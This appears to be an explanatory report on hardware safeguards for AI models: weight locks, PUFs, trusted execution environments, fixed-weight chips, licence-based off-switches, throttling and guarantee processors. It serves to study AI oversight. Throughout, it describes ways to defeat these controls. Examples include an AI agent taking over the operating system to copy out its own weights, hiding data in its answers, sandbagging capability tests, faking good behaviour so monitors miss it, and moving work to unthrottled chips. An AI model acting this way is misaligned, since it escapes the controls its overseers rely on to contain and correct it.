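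A thief has several ways to get around a soft lock. If the authorized form is the complete network, anyone with a large enough computer can run it without a shortcut. If the authorized form needs a special circuit, software can imitate the circuit. On one GPU, a language model with 2.7 billion weights processed 4,692 tokens per second with hardware support for pruned weights and 2,468 with software that imitated that support. A thief could make up for the lost speed by using twice as many GPUs.

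A thief who has suitable data can also retrain the model. When the lock targeted a machine that removes half the weights, image networks recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training images. Locks that targeted machines that remove fewer weights were harder to undo, and the networks never quite matched an unlocked one. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less computation than retraining, but it restored a lot of accuracy in some tests and hardly any in others.

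A soft lock may therefore discourage casual copying. But a model that can plan a cyberattack is still dangerous at half speed, and a group that can steal it can probably afford a few more GPUs to make up for the slowdown.

### Scrambling the weights

With a hard lock, the disk holds only the scrambled weights. When the authorized machine loads the model, it measures a property of its hardware, called a fingerprint, turns the result into a key and unscrambles the weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues tested this on an image network that labelled 95.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The right fingerprint restored exactly that accuracy, and any other fingerprint gave 10 per cent. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time and is needed only when the machine loads the model.

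A hard lock is only as strong as its fingerprint. To produce the clock fingerprint, a program makes a GPU add numbers repeatedly and counts how many clock cycles this takes. The team writes the count as five hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, so the fingerprint contains at most 20 bits:

16⁵ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible fingerprints

Each guess takes 1.3 seconds with one of the team's scrambling methods, so a thief could try every possible guess in about 16 days on one processor or 23 minutes on a thousand.

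Each guess takes that long because the team makes wrong guesses hard to recognize. A network's weights usually cluster around zero. With ordinary encryption, decrypting them with the wrong key produces evenly spread numbers, so a thief can quickly reject the guess. The team reshapes the weights before encrypting them and reverses the change after decryption, so that even a wrong key produces a realistic cluster. The thief then has to run the network on test pictures to check each guess. On the team's small test network, this raised the time per guess from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and each check would take far more computation for a large language model.

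A thief wouldn't have to guess, however, because the clock fingerprint identifies a type of GPU, not an individual one. The Nvidia RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 both produced the fingerprint 4b85a. Anyone who rented a card of the right type could measure its fingerprint and unlock the model. This lock could keep a model off some kinds of hardware, but it can't tie the model to one machine.

The team's second fingerprint uses the small rounding differences between GPUs that also make it hard to replay an incident exactly. This fingerprint depends on the version of the AI software as well as the GPU model, so a routine update could lock out the owner. If engineers made different GPUs produce exactly the same results, they would also remove some of the differences the fingerprint relies on.

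### A key from a chip's random flaws

A lock that ties a model to one machine must use something that differs between chips of the same type. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a key from a chip's random manufacturing variations. Similar variations make analog chips compute slightly different answers, but with a PUF they affect only the key, and the model's arithmetic stays digital.

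The best-known version uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each memory cell has two halves that push it towards opposite values, and one half is usually slightly stronger by accident, so the cell tends to start with the same value every time the power comes on. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 studies of PUFs that need no new circuits, only software that exposes the variations. In the SRAM start-up studies that report these figures, two chips differed in 43 to 51 per cent of their bits, close to the 50 per cent expected of unrelated random numbers, while at most about 10 per cent of the bits changed between readings of the same chip.

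Even one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, so the machine has to correct the changes. It can do this with a fuzzy extractor, which stores some harmless-looking helper data when the owner sets up the lock. Suppose that five cells start as 1 0 1 1 0 and the owner wants them to encode a key bit of 1, which the extractor repeats as 1 1 1 1 1. The helper data records where the two differ as 0 1 0 0 1. Later the third cell starts as 0 instead of 1, so the chip reads 1 0 0 1 0. The machine uses the helper data to flip the second and fifth bits, which gives 1 1 0 1 1. Most of these bits are 1, so it recovers the correct key bit.

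Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of 5 per cent for this kind of PUF. If errors are independent, three or more of a key bit's five cells will be wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, so a 256-bit key would contain at least one wrong bit in roughly one in four start-ups. With 11 cells per key bit, this would happen in about one in 700.

Error correction uses up some of the randomness. Anyone who reads the helper data in this example learns which of the five cells usually match, so the five cells together provide at most one secret bit. Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much randomness remains after error correction. If 256 bits remain, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many for a thief to try.

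Start-up values are normally available only while a machine is booting, which is enough to unlock a model once. A machine that needs the key later could use its main memory (DRAM). By reading DRAM slightly too fast and recording the errors, it can get a response in 3 to 90 milliseconds, but many manufacturers don't let software control the memory's timing. Other proposals use errors from an overclocked processor, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on an unmodified commercial chip.

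A PUF can also control a model's behaviour directly. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a network to be accurate only when each input comes with a pattern derived from the authorized device. A thief can still read the weights, but the network performs badly without the pattern.

### When the model is already running

Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief has the locked weights and the network's design but not the authorized machine. They don't consider attackers with physical access to that machine, or sophisticated attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as its power use. They say that none of their methods is secure on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could bypass them.

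Those assumptions fit the theft of a backup disk or an intercepted download, but not an AI agent that tries to copy itself. The agent is already on the authorized machine, and its unlocked weights are in memory. If it gained control of the operating system, it could send them to another computer as an ordinary file. Li and Merchant add that an attacker who controls the operating system, a driver or the chip's built-in software may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, or record and reuse its responses.

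A PUF-based lock would therefore still help if a permissions failure exposed stored files, but not if it exposed the machine's memory. Li and Merchant describe one design that narrows this gap by decrypting the weights inside the circuits that do the multiplication. That design needs a purpose-built chip, so it couldn't be added to existing machines.

The owner also has to plan for accidental lockouts. Chips age, drivers change and manufacturers revise their designs, and any of these could alter a fingerprint. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small changes, though this would make the lock less strict. If the chip breaks, the owner of a locked digital model can at least lock the original model to a new chip.

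### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that decrypts and runs a model while keeping other software out. It protects the weights while the model is running, which encrypting the stored file alone can't do.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines an Intel processor with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the computer's main operating system never has, and detects attempts to alter that memory. The system also encrypts the connections from the processor to the GPUs and between the GPUs. The company that runs the data centre can therefore operate the model without reading its weights or its users' questions.

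Before sending anything secret, the model's owner needs to know that the environment is genuine. In a process called attestation, the hardware measures the software loaded at startup and signs the result with a key that the owner can trace to the manufacturer. If the measurement matches the software the owner approved, the owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, which the machine otherwise has only as an encrypted file.

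Speed is no longer a strong objection. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found that protected mode reduced tokens per second by 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia H100s, and by less as the workload grew. On the newer B200s with well-chosen settings, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1 to 3 per cent for running a model and 10 to 13 per cent for training. Poor settings raised the loss for running a model to 30 or 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode, so an operator may also need spare capacity.

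None of these speed tests shows that the protection holds, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly leave that question out. The general weaknesses of trusted environments are well known. The time or power that a calculation takes may reveal something about secret data, people with physical access may tamper with the hardware, and the manufacturer's own code may contain mistakes. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys. A trusted environment makes theft much harder for an ordinary intruder or a dishonest data-centre employee, but it may not stop a well-equipped government that has the machine.

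Trusted environments are also less common outside data centres. Clifford and colleagues compared ten AI chips in 2024 and found that only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had a trusted environment. Li and Merchant list limited protected memory and slow adoption among the obstacles on phones and other small devices.

A more basic limit for AI safety is that the environment protects a model from its surroundings but doesn't restrict what the model does to them. Suppose an AI agent running inside the environment finds a flaw in the program that connects it to the internet. That program can read the weights, so the agent might be able to use it to send them out. The attestation would still look correct, because it describes only the software at launch. Enforcing rules on the model would take another device, such as a guarantee processor, which is a secure processor enclosed with an AI chip to check how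 people use the chip.

The same privacy can hide misuse. A data-centre company can't read the questions in a protected environment, so it can't tell whether a customer is using a model to write malware. The company could still measure the customer's power use or switch off the machine. Nvidia's protected mode also disables detailed performance-tracing tools because their records could leak secrets. Engineers investigating a fault therefore lose one source of information.

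On the other hand, attestation could help with oversight. If the measurement covered the weights and filters, a regulator could confirm that a company had loaded the version that passed its safety tests, without getting a copy of the model. A mortal analog machine can't be checked this way because there is no approved original to compare it with.

### Weights fixed in the circuit

Some chips have a model's weights built into the circuit at the factory, so they don't load a model. The Canadian company Taalas introduced one such chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs Meta's openly available language model Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and, by its own measurement, writes more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The American chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas. It completed the purchase in November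 for up to 2.9 billion dollars (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026; roughly, "AMD has bought the AI-chip developer Taalas") and plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs.

Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, not safety. Like analog in-memory computing, it saves time and energy by keeping the weights where the calculation happens. In the company's launch post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months. To save space, the HC1 stores its weights in three or six bits, which he admits makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Because the weights are still digital, a developer could test a software version with the same coarse weights before ordering chips.

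Fixed weights would still protect against some kinds of tampering if software safeguards failed. An intruder with full control of the computer couldn't retrain the model to remove its refusals or replace its weights with harmful ones. The model also couldn't change its own weights. Every working chip holds the weights that the developer tested, and those weights don't drift.

However, the HC1 isn't completely fixed. It supports low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights like those that Li, Wu and Chen trained for analog hardware. If a chip has fixed weights of 10 and 20 and an adapter adds −10 and −20, both totals are zero, so the fixed weights no longer affect the answer. In a large layer, an adapter can override only a small part of what the original weights do. That may still be enough to remove refusals if, as Shahani and Scheutz suspect, safety training makes only small changes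 to a model.

A designer could leave out the adapters to stop this kind of attack, but they are also the quickest way to correct a fault. Without them, the owner of an unsafe model would have to rely on filters, switch the chips off or wait for new ones. If the owner kept a single chip running for the two months that Taalas needs to make a replacement, it could write about 88 billion tokens:

17,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 60 days ≈ 88 billion tokens

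People couldn't read that output fast enough to supervise it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 minutes to read what the chip produces in one second, assuming a token averages three-quarters of a word.

Corrections would be even harder for a large model. At the HC1's density, a trillion weights would need about 125 chips, each with different weights, and a change that affected the whole model would require new versions of all of them. Bajic says a second generation will fit more weights on each chip and that the company planned to put a frontier model on it. If that succeeds, cheap and very fast models could become common before anyone has much experience of recalling one.

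Fixed weights also don't tie a model to a single machine. A factory can make thousands of identical chips, and a stolen chip works for whoever has it. If the chip has no circuit for reading out its weights, an AI agent can't send them elsewhere as a file. But the weights were a file during training and while engineers designed the chip, so intruders could steal that file from the developer or the factory. Anyone can download Llama's weights without stealing them.

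### Who can copy, inspect, correct and restore the model?

The table compares these digital methods with an analog machine that learned in place. "Owner" means whoever has the original weights or, for the analog machine, the device.

| Method | Copy | Inspect | Correct | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog machine that learned in place | Anyone who can measure it thoroughly, though the copy may need retraining | Anyone who can measure its conductances | The owner, by retraining each machine separately | The owner, approximately, with measurements made beforehand |
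| Hard lock with a PUF | The owner, or anyone who gets the key or reads the unlocked weights in memory | The owner, using the original | The owner, by locking a new version to each machine | The owner, exactly |
| Trusted execution environment | The owner, or anyone who breaks into the environment | The owner, but not the data-centre company | The owner, by sending new encrypted weights | The owner, exactly |
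| Fixed weights | The owner and the factory, or anyone who steals the design | The owner, using the original | The owner, by making new chips, or partly with adapters | The owner, by replacing a broken chip with an identical one |

The main advantage of the digital methods is that the owner keeps a readable original, but that file is also the easiest thing to steal. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the file on an offline computer and sending out only locked or encrypted versions. It then needs good security in one place instead of everywhere the model runs, although its safety team will need access to the file whenever they examine or correct the model.

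None of the methods protects people from the model's owner. A company that wants to use its model for harm has the key and can make as many working versions as it likes. The methods also don't change what the model does on an authorized machine. If training left the model with a harmful aim and the filters failed, it could still write malware or manipulate its users.

Distillation also bypasses all four, because it needs only the model's answers. *PDF* (2026) proposes adding a slight pattern, derived from a PUF, to a model's output probabilities. A student model trained on those probabilities picks up the pattern, so the owner can trace the copy to the device it came from. This works only after the copy has been made. The tests used small image networks and simulated PUFs.

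## Can a chip slow or stop an AI system when software fails?

A hardware lock has no effect on a model that is already running on its authorized machine. Slowing or stopping the model there requires a device that controls the chip. People who control the building can cut the power, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern AI hardware. But companies also sell powerful chips to places with little oversight, and thieves can move them, so people who want to cut the power may not be able to find the chips.

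### An off-switch that needs regular permission

Petrie proposes building a dead man's switch into the chip, so that the chip would work only as long as it kept receiving permission. A switch that waited for an "off" signal would be useless if whoever held the chip shielded it and kept it offline.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which all follow the same procedure:

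1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key that the factory built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
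4. Every operation that the block controls uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new licence to use it. Old licences don't work because they contain different random numbers. The chip stores only the public key, so taking it apart doesn't reveal how to make licences.

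Each block would control something simple that the chip can't do without. For example, a block could send data to the left if the first digit of the address is 0 and to the right if it is 1. If that block stops, data no longer reach the correct place and the calculation fails. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

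The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case one has an unknown flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and each monthly licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret bits. The next licence would contain about 25 unknown bits, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible values. At one guess per second, trying them all would take just over a year.

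Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured these blocks or tested them against physical attacks. He also thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

If the blocks worked, they would stop a model whose training and software safeguards had both failed, provided that the authorizer stopped issuing licences. The delay would depend on how long each licence lasts. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day, so a dangerous model could run for up to about 12 hours after the last one. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users, but a three-day licence would let the model run for up to 72 hours. A one-hour licence would stop the model within an hour, but a two-hour network failure would then stop every chip.

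### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Shutting down a chip also stops any harmless programs on it, so people may wait until they are certain of the danger. Ma and Forzani propose throttling instead, which reduces a chip's available resources while it runs. Their team at Princeton University tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100.

Most of the chosen cuts affect the chip's memory. A GPU keeps a model's weights in a large, relatively slow main memory. It copies the data it needs into the L2 cache, a smaller, faster store that all its processing cores can use. Each core also has its own, even faster memory, called shared memory.

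A language model works in two phases that use this memory differently. It first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. The table shows how much speed each phase lost when the team cut a resource to one eighth or made the cache's delay eight times as long. The last column gives the number of flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) the change would add to the chip.

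| Change | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous uses of shared memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The phases respond differently because they reuse data to different degrees. When the chip reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it can use each weight 4,096 times. A large cache keeps the data close by between uses. If the cache shrinks, the chip has to fetch the same data from main memory repeatedly. A longer memory delay hardly matters, because the chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits.

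When the chip generates text for 128 users, each user needs only one new token at a time, so the chip can use each weight only 128 times before it needs another. It soon has to wait for more weights from memory, so a longer memory delay slows it directly. A smaller cache makes little difference because the chip reuses little of the cached data. In the simulations, the shift from one pattern to the other occurred when the chip processed between about 512 and 1,024 tokens at once.

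The circuits can switch levels in a single clock cycle, but the model's speed takes longer to settle. While the model was reading a prompt, its speed settled within about 5,000 cycles of the deepest cut to shared memory and about 80,000 cycles of the deepest cut to cache size. The cache took longer because data in the disabled part remained usable until new data replaced it. The longer delay is about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second. (The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error.) The paper does not show a settling time for text generation.

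Throttling memory also slowed other work less than switching off processing cores did, which slowed nearly everything. With memory throttled, six ordinary GPU programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, mostly lost far less speed than the language model, although one of them also depended heavily on shared memory.

The results come from a simulator, so a real chip might behave somewhat differently. Ma and Forzani expect newer GPUs to respond similarly because they have the same basic kinds of memory.

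### What an 80 per cent cut achieves

A model that loses 80 per cent of its speed has 20 per cent left, so an hour of work takes five hours:

1 hour ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours

But the operator has to slow the right phase. For example, an AI agent's job might consist of 10 minutes of reading and 50 minutes of writing. Shrinking the cache would stretch the reading to 50 minutes but barely affect the writing, so the job would take about 1 hour 42 minutes. Lengthening the cache's delay instead would make the job take about 4 hours 20 minutes. With both changes, it would take a little over five hours, if they didn't affect each other.

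Throttling a model doesn't change its goals, but the extra time helps if people need to investigate a slow, complicated attack. A throttled model may still be faster than the people watching it. If throttling cut its speed from 50 tokens a second to 10, it would still write about 450 words a minute, nearly twice as fast as most people read. A short command to delete a database might contain 40 tokens, which the throttled model would write in four seconds instead of 0.8.

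Ma and Forzani argue that a model couldn't recover much speed by rewriting its own programs, because the programs they tested already adapt well to limited memory. It could switch to a smaller, faster model, which they count as a success because the smaller model would be less capable. However, five throttled chips can do roughly the work of one normal chip, so an agent with access to spare chips could spread its work over them. It could also move to chips without the device.

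### Something has to decide when to act

If nobody can alter the chip, as Ma and Forzani assume, the throttle is as independent of software as the Therac-20's protective circuits were. But unlike those circuits, it can't detect the danger itself, so it needs a trigger, which Ma and Forzani leave to other researchers.

If the trigger were a classifier on the chip, even an accurate classifier could raise many false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. If the classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it raises about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

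Throttling handles this better than a shutdown because a harmless job continues at a lower speed. Ma and Forzani want the response to match the level of suspicion, so a weak warning would lead to a small cut. But in this example, a small cut would also leave the nine dangerous sessions running at nearly full speed. The classifier would probably have to learn its task from examples too, so it might miss a model that behaved in an unfamiliar way. Building the classifier in hardware would protect it from tampering but wouldn't make its judgments correct.

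An authority would have to learn of the danger before it could send the signed command that triggers the throttle. It would usually learn this from logs and monitors, which are software, or from people who have already been harmed. If a model faked good behaviour and the monitors missed it, nobody would send the command. A model or a human attacker might also block the command.

Petrie's dead man's switch solves the problem of blocked commands because the chip stops when it receives no signal. The switch could instead slow the chip. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organization, in which a GPU with an expired licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so an hour of work would take just over four days.

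Requiring a chip's licence to be renewed regularly doesn't remove the need to judge whether the chip should keep running. If a computer renewed every licence unless someone objected, the chip would keep running when a failure went unnoticed. If a person reviewed each renewal, they would need evidence about the model, and a persuasive model might influence their decision. Petrie says his paper does not cover how to make authorization decisions.

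A strict limit on computation would need no such judgment while the model was running. The security blocks count operations in hardware, so an authorizer could approve only an hour's worth. The chip would stop at the limit even if every monitor had failed. This is the closest any of these devices comes to an ordinary interlock. However, it would stop medical research and a cyberattack at the same point, and a model could do a great deal of harm before reaching the limit.

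### Guarantee processors

A more flexible device could enforce different rules for different kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a small computer called a guarantee processor. This processor would check the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world and block anything that broke the rules. It could also sign statements about what the chip had done.

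Suppose that a rule requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds × 10,000 chips ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

Each chip performs only about 10²¹ operations, so no single guarantee processor could detect that the developer had passed the limit. Instead, the processors would exchange signed counts and add them up. They could then confirm that the total was above the limit without revealing the exact total or the model's design, which companies and governments may want to keep secret.

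Another possible rule is that weights may leave the enclosure only in an encrypted form that approved devices can read. If an AI agent took over the computer's operating system and sent its weights to an unapproved rented machine, that machine couldn't read them. This would add to the protection of a trusted execution environment, which doesn't restrict what a model sends out. Enforcing the rule also doesn't require judging the agent's intentions. However, the rule would still have to let ordinary answers through, and an agent might hide small amounts of data in them.

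Many harmful uses don't break a rule of this kind. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the guarantee processor can't tell the two uses apart. The processor could stop a training run when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might train the model to do badly on it. The report calls this a very difficult open problem. The same problem would arise if a model hid its abilities without being trained to do so.

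A guarantee processor also runs software, but that software is separate from the AI system and much simpler, so experts could check it more thoroughly. But someone has to be able to update the rules, and an attacker who gained control of the updates could change or remove the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could control the updates, depending on the purpose. The chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

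In *Part II* of the same report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) look for ways to build the device quickly. One is to adapt the network card that connects each AI chip to the others, because most of the data in a large training run already passes through it. To protect against a dishonest manufacturer, a designer could install three guarantee processors from different companies and use the majority result.

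The enclosure would detect drilling or cutting and then erase the chip's secret keys. It might also disable the chip permanently by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Similar enclosures already protect small security devices, four of which hold the highest rating under an American government standard. Nobody has publicly broken into those four, although researchers broke the security of an older IBM device. A sealed enclosure for an AI chip would have to let out a lot of heat.

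### Which controls are ready?

Ansari's April 2026 survey also rates how ready its 20 methods are. The table gives examples from each readiness level. Some methods belong to more than one level because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Registers of chips, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
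| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only when several parties approve |

The methods an international treaty would need most are mainly in the third row. A government can order companies in its own country to hand over records, but rival governments need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other. Inspections are an exception, because treaties in other fields already rely on them, but they take a lot of work and can't show what a chip does between visits.

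The ratings are Ansari's own judgment of published work, and he acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. He argues that a treaty device doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence for inspectors. A government laboratory could edit the circuits of one chip with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. He considers a hidden flaw added at the factory a more serious threat, because every chip in the production run would have it.

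Location checks are nearer to widespread use. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not announced any penalties. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. A March version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the government a year to introduce the checks and allows software,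 hardware or on-site audits. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress still had to pass the package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). These measures govern who holds the chips, and they don't prevent a model from behaving badly on a chip in an approved building.

### Abuse, new weaknesses and chips already sold

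A government that could withhold licences could shut down the computers of a rival company, a critic or another country. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a remote off-switch, because it would give a few chip-producing countries, especially the United States, power over them. Large AI companies might also use licensing to keep out smaller competitors and academic researchers.

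Dividing the power among several parties would help. If five countries each held a key and any three could approve a licence, no country could shut down the others' chips by itself, and a thief would need three keys. But if three countries lost their keys or refused to cooperate, every chip would eventually stop. Requiring all five keys would make theft harder, but a single lost key could then disable every chip.

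Guarantee processors could instead report violations without blocking them. This would give governments less power over chip owners, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous model.

Countries that can make their own chips could also leave the system and build chips without the device. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when that would be worthwhile. Roughly, suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a country, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a country that cheats has a 75 per cent chance of winning and the race has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, cheating is worth:

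0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost the same as keeping the agreement, and the team gives similar figures for the limits within which an agreement should hold. A country that thought the race was safer, or winning it more valuable, would have a reason to cheat.

The devices would also create new risks. An attacker who stole the authorizer's keys could run any chip, and one who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable every chip. A design flaw in the security blocks might also stop legitimate users. Someone could smuggle data out of an offline data centre by hiding it in the random numbers that the blocks send out. Petrie puts these messages at about 10 kilobytes. If each of 100,000 chips sent two a day and an attacker controlled the contents, the messages could leak a one-terabyte model in 500 days.

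Chips already in use are harder to deal with because nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to put guarantee processors into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Replacing the network cards in existing machines would be quicker, as would updating the built-in software of existing chips to require licences, if the manufacturers cooperated. But an attacker with physical access might get round the update by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks whether its software is genuine.

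Older chips would soon provide only a small share of total computing power. Research that Petrie cites found that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles about every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide only about 8 per cent of the total after three years (1 ÷ 2³·⁶). That might be too little to train a frontier model. However, running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the old chips could still run any model they can run today.
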